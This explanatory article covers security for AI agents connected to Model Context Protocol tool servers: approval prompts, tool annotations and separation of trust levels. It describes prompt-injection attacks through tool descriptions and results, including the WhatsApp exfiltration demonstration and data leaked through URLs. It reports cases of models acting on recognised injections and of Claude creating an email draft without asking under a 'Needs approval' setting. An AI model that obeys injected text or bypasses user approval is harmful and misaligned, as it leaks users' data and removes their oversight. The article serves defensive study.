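# Human approval and separation of trust levels in AI agents that connect to tool servers

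## What can go wrong when one AI agent is connected to several tool servers?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model itself only produces text. To read a mailbox, query a database or pay an invoice, the agent needs a tool server, which is a program that offers actions such as "search mail" or "create file" and performs them on request. Most agents reach their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers used to write separate connecting code for every service, but MCP gives them one interface for all of them. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted 18,770 active servers in the official registry.

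An agent connected to several tool servers reads text from all of them. Some of that text comes from strangers and can contain instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them. For example, a web page containing such instructions may lead the agent to send out the contents of a private mailbox. Two defences work on the user's side of the connection. With approval, the agent pauses before a sensitive action until a person allows or refuses it. With context separation, trusted and untrusted servers run apart, so that text from one group cannot steer actions in the other. How much either defence can do depends on how a tool call works.

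### How a tool call works

The client is the application on the user's side, such as a chat program or a code editor, that runs the agent, holds the conversation and sends requests to the servers. The Model Context Protocol's architecture document calls the whole application the "host" and uses "client" for each of its connections, one per server. Many writers use "client" for the whole application, and the difference matters little to the security argument.

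The model produces each step from its context, which is all the text it receives beforehand. The context contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier tool calls.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tool calls, uses a weather service as its example. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its only tool, `get_weather`, with a one-line description in plain English and a schema that takes a single argument, a city name or zip code. The client adds this to the model's context. If the user then asks whether it is warm in New York, the model writes a call to `get_weather` with the argument "New York", and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message. The server looks up the weather and returns a short text (72°F, partly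 cloudy), which the client adds to the context. The model then either answers the user or makes another call.

Real tasks involve chains of many tool calls. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) uses travel planning as an example. Given a prompt of a few words, an assistant works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa rules, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary. Several tools provide this information, and what one tool returns can affect the next call to another.

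The server's author writes the tool descriptions, and the server can return any text as a result. Both enter the agent's context as plain text, alongside the user's words.

### Prompt injection and its two entrances

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, hoping the model will follow them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into a data field. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces the problem to language models' ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. Everything a model receives ends up in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and it cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source.

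*Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) argues that MCP's design repeats a mistake of early telephone networks, because data and commands travel through one natural-language channel. Those networks carried their control tones on the same line as callers' voices, and hobbyists learned to control them by whistling the tones.

Tool descriptions are the first way an attacker can reach the agent. They are free text with no length limit, and they enter the agent's context before the user has asked for anything. A server can therefore influence an agent that never calls its tools. The attacker has to get the server installed, but servers are distributed as ordinary software packages and registry entries, so publishing one and waiting may be enough.

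In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often a malicious server's attacks on an agent succeed. They connected each agent to a malicious server and to a legitimate one with tools for handling files and making web requests, then gave it a harmless user request. Most of the attacks were in the malicious server's tool descriptions and tried to make the agent hand over a planted secret. They tested every combination of 45 attack scenarios, 18 models and 12 set-ups, which were eleven frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and a direct connection to a model as a baseline. Across the 9,720 combinations, excluding errors and skipped runs, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded.

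In 12.1% of the attacks counted as successful, the secret verifiably reached the researchers' collecting server. In most of the others, the agent had made a call aimed at the attacker's address or had opened the planted file, often through a dummy tool that sent nothing. The success rate is best read as the rate at which agents began to act on an attacker's instructions.

The differences between models matter more than the average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of runs and Amazon's Nova Pro in 49.7%. The choice of framework made little difference, with nine of the twelve set-ups failing between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time, and none of the twelve inspected the descriptions that passed through it. Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic's recent models did far better than their predecessors, but Mistral Large 3 fell for 43.7% of the attacks, compared with 21.6% for the version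 before it. A model can also recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it identified the injection in its own output and then made the call anyway.

An attacker can also get instructions to the agent through a tool result. The attacker only has to write somewhere that a legitimate server will later read, such as a web page, an email, a calendar invitation, or a comment on a software project, and doesn't need a server of their own. Such content is outsider text, meaning text that someone other than the user or a trusted party can write. A server that is working correctly will return the attacker's instructions along with the rest of the text.

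Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested this kind of attack on agents that work through a computer's command line. They set 40 realistic tasks and planted instructions in material the agent would come across, such as files, settings and program output. Across 19 models, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so agents that avoided the attack had mostly just carried on with their task. The average is a poor guide to agents that run on leading models of late 2026, because several of the tested models are small or old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. The agents did not use MCP, but the attack works by the same route, through material that the agent reads during its work and then acts on.

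### One context for all servers

MCP isolates servers from one another. Under its design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so a weather server should not be able to read the mail server's data. Each connection links the client to exactly one server, which receives only the information it needs, while the client keeps the full history.

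An injected instruction can work without that access. The client gathers every server's output into one context and, as Maloyan and Namiot (2026) point out in *Breaking the Protocol*, does not track where each passage came from. Text from server A can contain an instruction to call server B. The model can use both servers and may make the call with all the authority the user has granted. Server B then receives a well-formed request from a client it trusts and has no reason to refuse. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because someone else has tricked it into using its legitimate authority.

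Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of servers while keeping one of them under an attacker's control. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. The upward trend is still useful, and it makes sense because each added server gives the attacker more tools to misuse through an injected instruction. The researchers also tested a standing instruction to the model never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation. For attacks that crossed from one server to another, it lowered the success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%.

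The NSA's guidance of May 2026 describes a case in which a trusted third-party server connected an agent to WhatsApp. Researchers added a malicious server to the same agent, and the client exposed WhatsApp messages that only the trusted server held. According to the NSA, this worked because the client was connected to both servers and the malicious server's tool description manipulated how the client used the trusted one.

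The security company Invariant Labs published the demonstration in April 2025, in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The malicious server offered a seemingly trivial tool that returns a fact of the day. The tool's description contained instructions about the WhatsApp server's message-sending tool, and these could influence the agent even if it never called the fact-of-the-day tool. The agent then sent out the user's chat history through WhatsApp itself. Confining the malicious server's code would not have prevented the theft, because that code took no part in it. The NSA writes that the messages leaked without the user's notice or approval, whereas Invariant Labs reports that the clients did ask for confirmation and that an ordinary user could easily have given it without seeing anything wrong.

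Two days later, Invariant Labs added a second experiment that used no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, which any stranger with a phone number can do. When the agent listed recent chats, the tool result included the message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. This attack took more effort than the first, perhaps because, as Invariant Labs suspects, models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions.

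Data can leak between servers even when there is no attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) follows agents through legitimate tasks with eight MCP servers and looks for cases where an agent reads a sensitive value, such as a password, and later writes it across a trust boundary. Neither step is harmful on its own. Some tasks require the transfer, but in others the agent could have left the sensitive value out and did not.

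### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an agent can leak data to an attacker. It names three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to outsider text
- a way to send data out

An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send data out. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the private data was the chat history, the outsider text was the malicious description (or, in the second experiment, the incoming message), and the message-sending tool could send the data out. People tend to overlook the third condition. Any tool that can make a web request meets it, because the request can carry the data.

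An agent might start with one tool that runs read-only queries on a company's customer database. This gives it access to private data, but as long as customers can't write into the records, it doesn't read text from outsiders, and it has no way to send data out. The user then adds a second tool that fetches web pages. This tool is also read-only and has no access to private data by itself. But web pages contain text written by outsiders, and a request for a page can carry data out. Together the two tools complete the trifecta, even though a reviewer would have found no fault in either one alone.

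Risk depends on the session, meaning one run of an agent with a particular set of tools. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote in March 2026 that "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server". In their example, whether an email-search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can do. They also cite a demonstration in which a calendar server delivered an attacker's text from a calendar event, and a separate tool for running code did the damage. This matters to anyone who vets servers one at a time, because installing a new server can change the risk of every server already installed, even if none of those has changed.

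Sometimes a single server brings all three capabilities, as GitHub's did in a 2025 case. This may be common. *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on an analysis of hundreds of popular MCP servers and agent add-ons by the security vendor Noma Security. Half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. The result is plausible for products like mail and messaging, which are designed to read strangers' messages and send replies, though a security vendor has an interest in alarming numbers.

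The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete files or make a payment needs only text from an outsider and a tool that can do the damage, even if the session has no way to send data out. Of the 56 attack scenarios in INFUSE, only 11 aim to extract data. The others corrupt data, disable safeguards, create administrator accounts or bring in unverified software.

To prevent theft, Willison advises removing one of the three capabilities. He considers even a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison still held this view in June 2026 and considered the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict. Attacks on the best models succeed in well under 1% of test runs, so not everyone will want so strict a standard. But a fixed set of test attacks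 is milder than a person who adapts after each failure, and an agent that reads hundreds of messages a day gives an attacker many attempts.

### What servers do about it

Servers could clean the text before they return it, and the MCP specification of July 2026 requires them to "sanitize tool outputs", but few seem to do so. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that 92.3% of the server tools they examined passed external text to the model without sanitising it.

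Zhang and colleagues started from a public ranking of the 100 most popular MCP servers and drew 20 at random from the 86 that remained after checks. The sample included the servers for GitHub, Slack, Notion and Google Workspace. They took up to ten tools from each server, 177 in total. An automated scanner, using only the tools' descriptions and other metadata, flagged 143 as possibly open to prompt injection. The researchers then read the source code of the flagged tools and found no sanitising in 132, partial filtering in five and effective sanitising in six.

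The 92.3% is a share of the 143 tools that a scanner had already flagged as suspicious. The study doesn't establish whether the 34 unflagged tools cleaned their output, but even if they all did, the share in the full sample would be about 75%. The sample also leans towards well-maintained software, since the service providers themselves maintain 12 of the 20 servers. Less popular servers may do worse, but the study has no data on them.

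Some tools without sanitising are still no use to an attacker, because they return only a number or a confirmation, which leaves no room for an instruction. When the researchers ran the 143 tools, 104 passed on content that could carry one. In controlled tests they confirmed 95 of the 177 tools as vulnerable, meaning that an attacker's text can reach the context in usable form, whether or not a given model then obeys it. The other 82 are unconfirmed but not necessarily safe, because the team could not ethically or practically test them all.

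Better servers would solve only part of the problem. It is sound practice for a server to return less when the agent needs only a count or a status, but a mail-search tool has to return the mail to be useful, and filtering natural language for hidden instructions is unreliable. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a pattern-matching scanner on tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, along with 7.2% of a set of harmless descriptions. In Krakauer and Schaad's case study of a file-transfer server for business use, conventional controls in the server's code worked as predicted, but the controls against injection failed for reasons outside that code. Even a flawless server cannot judge what effect its output will have, because it cannot observe the other servers whose text shares the same context.

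That leaves the client, which passes all text from the servers to the model and all calls from the model to the servers. Under MCP's architecture document, the client also controls connections, handles user consent and assembles the context. How well it does these jobs depends on its developers. The NSA quotes a statement from the protocol's own documentation that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and the specification only recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls. The client alone therefore determines which calls run, whom it asks before running them, and which servers share a context.

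## How does a client decide when to ask the user?

After the model writes a tool call, the client can hold the request until a person approves it. In the simplest clients, a few lines of ordinary code determine whether to ask, and an instruction hidden in an email cannot change what that code does.

Suppose a user asks an agent with access to a mail server to tell a colleague that Thursday's meeting has moved. A typical client then takes these steps:

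1. The model proposes a call to a tool such as `send_mail`, with the recipient, the subject and the text as arguments.
2. The client looks for a stored rule that covers the call. A rule can block the call, require a question every time, or let the call run without asking (an allow rule).
3. If no rule settles the matter, the client classifies the call. Looking up a contact would normally count as harmless, and sending mail as sensitive.
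4. The client runs a harmless call straight away. For a sensitive one it shows a prompt, and the user allows or refuses. After a refusal, the model learns that the call did not run and can try another way or ask the user what to do.
5. The client stores the answer. Permission given once lapses after the call, and permission for the session lasts until the session ends. "Always allow" creates a permanent allow rule, which the client will find at step 2 from then on.

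A client that stores the user's answer should tie it to one connection. The Model Context Protocol specification asks for unique tool names only within one server, so two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, and even the name a server gives itself may not be unique. Without that tie, a stored rule such as "always allow `search`" would extend to a server the user had never considered. The client also decides how long a session lasts. Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped sessions from the protocol in July 2026, and products end them at different points.

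### What the specification asks of clients

The specification of 28 July 2026 leaves most of this procedure to developers. Its page on tools says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop with the ability to deny" tool calls. In technical standards, a capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. The same page says "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so a client that never asks the user can still conform to the standard.

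Model Context Protocol also recommends that clients make clear which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and show the user a call's arguments before sending it. Showing the arguments is meant to prevent data theft, since stolen data is usually sent out in them. The page does not define "sensitive", so each developer decides which operations count. Model Context Protocol (2025) sounded much firmer in the overview of the previous version, writing that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Taken literally, that would require a prompt for almost every call, and few products prompt that often.

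The specification is stricter about another kind of dialog, which users could easily mistake for an approval prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes how a server that has received a call can reply that it needs more information from the user before it can finish. The client shows the server's request as a form, which the user can accept, decline or dismiss. If the user accepts, the client sends the call again with the answers attached. In one example, the server requests the user's GitHub username. For passwords, payment credentials and similar secrets, the server must direct the user to a web page instead, so that the secret never passes through the client or the model's context.

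Clients MUST show which server is making the request, give the user clear ways to decline or cancel, and let the user correct a form before sending it. Before opening a web page, they must display its domain and get the user's consent.

The client shows an approval prompt before the server receives anything. A server can also request input from the user, but by then it already has the call's arguments, and the server's author wrote the question. A well-designed payment server can use such a request to have the user confirm a payment on the server's own page, which helps even if the client didn't ask for approval. Someone who writes a malicious server has no reason to include such a request, so these requests cannot replace approval.

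Servers can also supply small interactive pages for the client to display. According to the Model Context Protocol release notes (2026), an action started from such a page goes through the same consent path as a direct tool call.

### Tool annotations

To classify a call, a client needs information about what the tool does. Since March 2025, servers have been able to describe a tool's behaviour in tool annotations. Four of these annotations relate to risk, and each is set to true or false.

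| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if missing | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False | Skip the prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
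| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the result for outsider text |

According to *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable*, the reference page for the Model Context Protocol's PHP library, `idempotentHint` is meaningful only for tools that are not read-only.

The defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them has to treat a weather tool without annotations like a tool that deletes files, and ask the user about both. In March 2026 the maintainers of Model Context Protocol wrote that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Missing annotations therefore cause needless prompts in a strict client, while a lenient one has to guess when to ask.

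Clients most often use annotations to trigger confirmation prompts. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the model calls `delete_file`, the client can list the files before any are deleted. `openWorldHint` also matters after a call, because the result may contain an attacker's text. Depending on the setting, "external" could mean anything beyond the company network or anything beyond the user's own computer. The maintainers advise treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

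An annotation is only as reliable as the server that supplies it, since a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. When developers first discussed the proposal, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of information it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint and requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reference page for the C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position and advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

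That advice may be stricter than it needs to be. If an unknown server marks its tool as destructive, the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. Reassuring annotations are the dangerous ones, because they can lead the client to skip a prompt. A client could accept warnings from any server but reassurances only from trusted ones.

The specification's one firm rule about annotations depends on which servers are "trusted", and each client decides that for itself. According to the maintainers' post of March 2026, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. If a user is persuaded to install a malicious server, the rule does not stop that server's false "read-only" label from switching off the approval prompt in these clients.

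Even an accurate annotation describes a tool as a whole, not a particular call. A tool that runs database commands can look up an address or erase a table, depending on the command. Its author has to mark it as destructive, so the client will ask the user about harmless lookups too, unless it also examines the arguments. Annotations also cannot block a tool's actions. The maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing (running software in a restricted environment) to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

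As of March 2026, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by annotation. The closest feature in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on.

A group led by staff from GitHub and OpenAI has been reviewing tool annotations since April 2026, though it can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists the group's open questions, including whether annotations should be able to change between calls, whether results should also carry them, and how they should relate to human approval. Pending proposals include labels for trust and sensitivity.

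### How products differ

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026, including coding agents and enterprise platforms. Fifteen could ask for approval while the agent was running. Sixteen let people limit which files, tools or networks the agent could reach, and 14 accepted written policies. The survey relies on public documentation, so it is more reliable on which features exist than on how they behave.

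The products used different tests for when to ask. Google's Gemini CLI, in its restricted mode, asked about every action. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and asked only when an action would cross its boundary. The code editor Cursor estimated the risk and asked when it exceeded a threshold. Microsoft's Agent Framework could also ask when the agent had low confidence.

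A sandbox works well for commands and files on the user's computer. It helps less with a call to a remote mail server, which takes effect elsewhere, so the client needs another way to classify such calls. The agent's confidence seems to be the weakest test against prompt injection, because a model that has mistaken an attacker's instruction for the user's may be as confident as usual.

Clients also gave users different choices. ChatGPT's Actions feature offered only "allow" and "deny". Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI and the agent Manus could remember a user's answer. LangChain, a code library for building agents, let the user edit a call's arguments before approving it, which is useful when, for example, only the recipient is wrong.

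The prompts varied just as much in what they showed. ChatGPT Actions and Manus, by default, asked for permission with almost no detail. Claude Code displayed the raw command, which helps programmers but probably not many others. For file edits it showed the exact changes, as did the coding agent Devin for code it submitted for review. Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays appeared in less common kinds of approval, such as reviews of whole plans, while the typical prompt showed one line of raw command text. If a prompt leaves out arguments such as a message's recipient, the user cannot tell whether the message is going to a colleague or an attacker.

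### What commercial agents did in practice

A product's behaviour may not match its settings. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They tested Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, along with OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They used new accounts, gave the agents access to a test mailbox or a folder where the product allowed it, and repeated their tasks under each permission setting.

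In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, they found no permissions to set for the remote browser. ChatGPT used Gmail there without asking, so whether the user got a prompt depended on how the agent reached the mailbox.

Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the call appeared in the browser's log with the tag `approvalRequired: false`. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They concluded that a model was sometimes approving calls without notifying the user. When asked, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request, though a model's account of its own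 reasons is weak evidence.

The harm here was small, because the researchers had asked for the draft and a draft stays in the mailbox. But a person who selects "Needs approval" expects to be asked. According to Michael and Roesner, users could turn off the hidden review only by revoking access to the tool entirely. Codex also had an automated reviewer, but it was a visible setting, off by default. Once a user switched it on, it applied to every tool in the session.

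Stored permissions can also be hard to revoke. In Claude Cowork, users could not withdraw a folder permission from a session once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user reopened it from the history. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

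Both studies describe products as they were in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic has since changed its default. Wang and colleagues had written that no deployed system trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) that, from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks tool calls in the person's place. An update of 22 October extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. Anthropic promised to email enterprise administrators before changing their default.

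Under the new default, the client still checks stored rules first. It ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run, because those would bypass the reviewer. The reviewer then examines the remaining calls. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To go ahead with one, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

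Users can choose a different default, and administrators can set one for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But many Claude users who have left the settings alone no longer see a prompt for most actions. Anthropic now tells users that an automated check makes these decisions, which was not clear to someone who chose "Needs approval" in June.

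### When an approved server changes

A stored approval reflects what the server offered when the user approved it. The NSA says that a trusted server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval, often without users knowing, so a harmless service could later gain access to sensitive resources. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use, so a user who inspected it at the start would have found nothing wrong.

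Under the July 2026 specification, servers that support change notifications SHOULD send one when their list of tools changes, and the client can then fetch the new list. The rules for tools don't require the client to show the user what changed or to ask again. They forbid a server from changing its list as a side effect of other requests, but a malicious server can ignore this rule.

A client can ask the user again if a tool has changed since they approved it. When the user approves a server, the client saves a copy of each tool's name, description, arguments and annotations. Every time it fetches the tool list, it compares the new version with the saved one, whether or not the server announced a change. If a tool differs, the client suspends its allow rules and shows the user both versions. The client also has to keep the new description out of the model's context until the user accepts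 it, because the description could otherwise steer the agent towards other tools before the user has answered.

A client cannot safely treat edits to a tool's description as cosmetic, because even a small edit can inject an instruction. A client that asks for approval again only when a tool gains an argument or stops being read-only would miss such an edit. However, honest servers change often, so asking after every edit would interrupt users frequently.

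Comparing descriptions also fails if the server's behaviour changes but its description doesn't. If the server runs on the user's own computer, the client can insist on the exact version the user approved. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without any visible sign, so the user needs limits that hold whatever the server does, such as an account that can read mail but not send it.

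## When does a person's approval stop an injected action?

Approval stops an injected action only if the client asks about the right call in time and the person notices that something is wrong. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on the supervision of AI agents, argues that a person in the loop is no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the damage. For tool calls, five conditions have to hold:

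1. The harmful call triggers a prompt.
2. The prompt shows the real tool, arguments and destination.
3. The call that runs is the one the person approved.
4. The harm is visible in that call.
5. The reviewer remembers what the user asked for.

An injected action can get through if the approval prompt doesn't appear, if the prompt is inaccurate, or if the person doesn't notice the harm. A well-built client can prevent the first two failures, but it relies on the person to notice the harm, and people often miss it.

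### Harmful calls that trigger no prompt

Suppose an injected instruction tells an agent to delete a folder of contracts. The server has marked its deletion tool as destructive, so the client asks the user to approve the call, and the user, who never wanted anything deleted, refuses. Data theft is harder to catch this way because clients may let read-only calls run without asking, and a read-only call can still send data out.

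An agent reads a web page by sending the site the page's address, which can carry extra text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can use injected instructions to get the model to open an address on the attacker's site with private data added to it, such as the user's email address. The attacker then reads the data in the site's log. The user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background while the agent loads an image or previews a link. The tool's "read-only" label is still accurate, because the tool sent the data without changing anything.

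Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had used web addresses to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude through its page-reading tool. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

None of MCP's four risk annotations shows whether a tool can send data out. The closest is `openWorldHint`, which marks tools that may interact with outside parties. A careful client could skip the approval prompt only for tools that a trusted server marks as read-only and without outside contact, but it would then prompt the user before every web search. Calling a tool also sends its arguments to whoever runs the server, even if the tool never opens a web page. For example, if an agent gives a weather tool on a stranger's server an account number instead of a city, the stranger receives that number.

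OpenAI uses a narrower test for web addresses. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of public pages, and the agent can open an address automatically if that exact address is in the index. Such an address is unlikely to contain a user's private data because it existed independently of the conversation. For any other address, either the agent has to try a different site or the user is warned that the link may share information from the conversation. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites was not enough, partly because a trusted site can forward a request elsewhere. Strict lists also cause frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings.

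The test only prevents leaks through the address, and a page that passes it can still contain injected instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that when ChatGPT detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Most people can judge the information more easily than a long web address.

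### What the prompt has to show

An agent might ask, "Share the meeting notes with the team?" when the call it has prepared would share the payroll file with an outside address. A user who sees only the question will probably say yes, but has good reason to refuse if the tool, the file name and the recipient are also shown.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) says that many coding agents write the description in the approval prompt themselves, so an agent under an attacker's influence can present a harmful action as harmless. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, have a similar problem because the computer they connect to may be compromised. They show transaction details on their own screen, which the computer's software cannot alter. Weng proposes a similar arrangement for agents, in which a trusted component outside the agent intercepts the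 real action and builds the prompt from it. The agent cannot change or answer this prompt, and any explanation from the agent appears separately, labeled as untrusted.

An MCP client should be able to display the file and the recipient in a tool call fairly easily, because each argument has its own field and the client doesn't need to interpret anything. The commands that coding agents run are harder to display usefully, because a short command can start a long script. Weng's prototype analyses each command and the scripts it refers to, and warns the user when it cannot work out what a command would do.

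Weng tested the prototype on two public catalogues of commands. The first lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. Weng turned these into 1,330 commands, and the prototype flagged 90.0% of them. The rest would have run without a prompt, all because they used a program the prototype trusted. The other catalogue contains 28,798 examples of everyday use, and the prototype would have interrupted the user for 95.9% of them.

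Most of these prompts would have shown the user only a warning that the prototype could not inspect the command. That warning is nearly useless because it appeared for 87% of the everyday commands and 60% of the abusive ones. Trusting more programs would reduce prompts but let more attacks through, and Weng concludes that a component with access only to the commands cannot avoid this trade-off. The prototype also assumes a secure display and complete interception of the agent's actions, neither of which Weng built. The study did not examine whether people would understand an accurate prompt.

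*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a web browser. There the software has to work out from the page's structure what a click will do, because the person sees the action only through the dialog.

### Running exactly what the person approved

If a user approves a €200 payment to a plumber and an injected instruction changes the account number before the payment goes out, the approval should no longer count. In Weng's design, the trusted component stores the approval with a hash of the exact action, which is a short value that changes if any part of the action changes. Before running an action, the component computes its hash and refuses to run the action if the hash differs from the stored one. The prototype refused all three altered actions in Weng's test, which confirms that the mechanism works as designed, provided the agent has no other way to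 act.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes another method, in which the system saves the complete call when it requests approval and runs that saved copy after the person approves. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime without any risk that the arguments will change.

In MCP, the client must resend a call when the server requests more information from the user. The user's answers go in a separate field, so the client can still check that the tool and the original arguments match what the user approved.

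An approval should also work only once. If the payment to the plumber times out, the agent may try again without knowing whether the first attempt went through. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls against formally specified rules. The system records each call before running it and accepts a user's confirmation only once, so a second payment needs a new approval. The confirmation also applies only to the state of the data at the time, so a relevant change to the account would require a new one. A user who chooses "always allow" gives up these protections, because the rule covers future calls with arguments that nobody has seen.

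Even an unchanged call can have an unexpected effect. A user might approve an email to a mailing list of five colleagues, and someone might add a customer to the list before the message is sent. The email would then reach an outsider, even though the address in the call is the same. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls this problem "stale consent". It proposes EffectGuard, a tool that does a trial run of a risky action and asks the user to approve the effect, in this case the list of actual recipients. Immediately before the real run, EffectGuard checks that the effect is still within what the user approved.

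The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 calls that language models had proposed in four simulated settings. Approving the tool, the session or the arguments let an unsafe, broader effect through in 7.8% of cases, while EffectGuard let none through and blocked no harmless calls. The 7.8% figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because the rate depended heavily on tool design and was much higher for tools that looked up their targets at the last moment. To use the same method, an MCP client would need servers that can preview a call, and it would have to trust those previews to be accurate.

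### Harm that one call does not reveal

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that an accurate approval prompt would not reveal. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and tells it that the outside auditor may receive only the summary totals. Injected instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would give the auditor the data that the user wanted to withhold.

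Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the call to earlier steps. A local violation is evident from the call and its arguments, as when the agent tries to send a file to a forbidden recipient. Showing the real destination is enough to expose a forbidden recipient, but it does not help in the invoice case, where the destination is correct.

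A reviewer who opened the attachment would probably notice the raw rows. But approval prompts often show only a file name, and a reviewer cannot always tell from the contents where they came from. For example, if the user had ruled out figures from a confidential ledger, a total taken from that ledger would look like any other total.

To recognise the violation, the reviewer must also remember the restriction. A user might tell an agent in the morning not to contact suppliers yet, then spend hours on something else before being asked to approve an email to one. In interviews for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), eight of twelve participants wanted to work this way, leaving an agent running while they did other work and reviewing the results later.

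The client cannot leave the judgement to a model that reads the user's request. Wang and colleagues argue that requests such as "fix this bug" leave out too much for any automated check to settle borderline cases reliably, and that only the user can supply the missing information.

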